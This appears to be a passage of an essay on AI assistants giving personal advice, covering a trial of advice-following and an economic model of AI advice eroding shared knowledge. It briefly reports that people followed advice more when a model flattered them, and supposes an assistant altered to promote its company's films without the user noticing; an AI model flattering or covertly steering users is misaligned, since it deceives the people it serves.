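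The small gain suggests that the data carried something useful. But all the data came from forms that participants had just filled in, so the trial tested knowledge that people could already state. The trial also shows why the rate at which people follow advice is a poor measure of its quality. People followed advice more often when the model flattered them, although this finding comes from an exploratory analysis. Those who followed advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who were ready to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

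Every group had conversations, so the trial can't show whether both kinds of chat helped. An average near zero could also result from large effects in opposite directions, as Egan and colleagues warned about rehousing. Luettgau and colleagues looked for this by counting people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had become clearly worse, and found about 6 to 8 per cent in every group.

After a single conversation with a model from May 2024, people readily acted on its suggestions. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they had done so. This doesn't show what an assistant could do after a year of conversations. Companies already plan for longer memory, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new Model Spec has guidance on using past chats and memories. Luettgau and colleagues expect that an assistant with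 more context might have more influence than theirs did, but that influence might not do people more good. To find out, researchers could give everyone the same assistant for a year, switch on its memory for a random half, and ask both the participants and their friends how the participants were doing.

### When advice replaces learning

People who rely on good advice may also stop finding things out for themselves. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar built a mathematical model of the consequences. In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of one's own context, such as how much risk one can bear. Someone who makes the effort to learn gets both at once. When she decides how much effort to make, she considers the benefit of knowing her own context but ignores what she adds to general knowledge, because that mostly benefits other people.

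An accurate AI system tells her about her own context, so she makes less effort and the community's general knowledge grows more slowly. That knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If the stock of it measures how precisely people can estimate the truth, then

next stock = 1 / (1/(stock + new learning) + drift),

where drift is how much the world changes from one period to the next. Suppose drift is 0.1 and the stock is 5. People then have to add 5 units of new learning in each period just to keep it there. If AI advice halves their learning to 2.5, the stock falls to about 4.3 in the next period, and it would settle at about 3.9 if they went on learning at that rate. But they wouldn't, because knowing your own context is less useful when you understand less about the subject in general. So they make still less effort, and the stock falls further.

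How far the stock of knowledge falls depends on how strongly people's effort responds. The Stone Center, the research centre at MIT that published the model, says in its summary *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) that AI would erode knowledge but not eliminate it in professions with compulsory training. If effort responds strongly and the AI is accurate enough, the stock falls to zero. People then get excellent advice about their own context but can't use it. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a moderately accurate AI could leave people better off than a very accurate one, and they consider a policy of limiting its accuracy. They also find that better ways of sharing what people learn always help.

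The model shows how a collapse could happen but is not evidence that one will. The best evidence so far is that people have become less active on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and on parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can replace.

Some of this fits learning how to live. A woman who works out why she was miserable in a job learns about herself, and also something about jobs that she can pass on to her niece. If an assistant had just told her to resign, the niece might hear nothing useful. But several of the model's assumptions fit badly. In the model, knowledge of one's own context is worthless without general knowledge, but the widow can use her knowledge that she hates silence without any theory of old age. What people know about friendship or grief probably also goes out of date more slowly than what they know about software, so a community needs less new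 learning to maintain it. And people pick up much of it by living, without deciding to make an effort.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the critic Hollis Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and no differences in what people prefer, and argues that adding the missing generation would change its main results. Older people in families do pass on what they have learned, even to grandchildren who made no effort to find it out. But a grandmother can only pass on what she learned herself, so if her grandchildren leave every hard decision to an assistant, this may only delay the loss.

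A different loss may be larger in reality than in the model. People in the model live for one period, and each new person's context is unrelated to anyone's before. In real life, what someone learns about herself at thirty is still useful at fifty, so she has a stronger reason to keep learning than people in the model do, and more to lose if she stops. Suppose a man lets an assistant plan his evenings for five years. The evenings may be pleasant, but he will have had little practice in working out what he enjoys, and if the company changed the assistant to promote its own films, he might not notice.

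The assistant might also miss a change in his tastes, because it learned them from evenings he had planned himself, and its newer records mostly show him accepting its suggestions. He could leave one evening a week unplanned, which would give them both some new evidence of what he likes.
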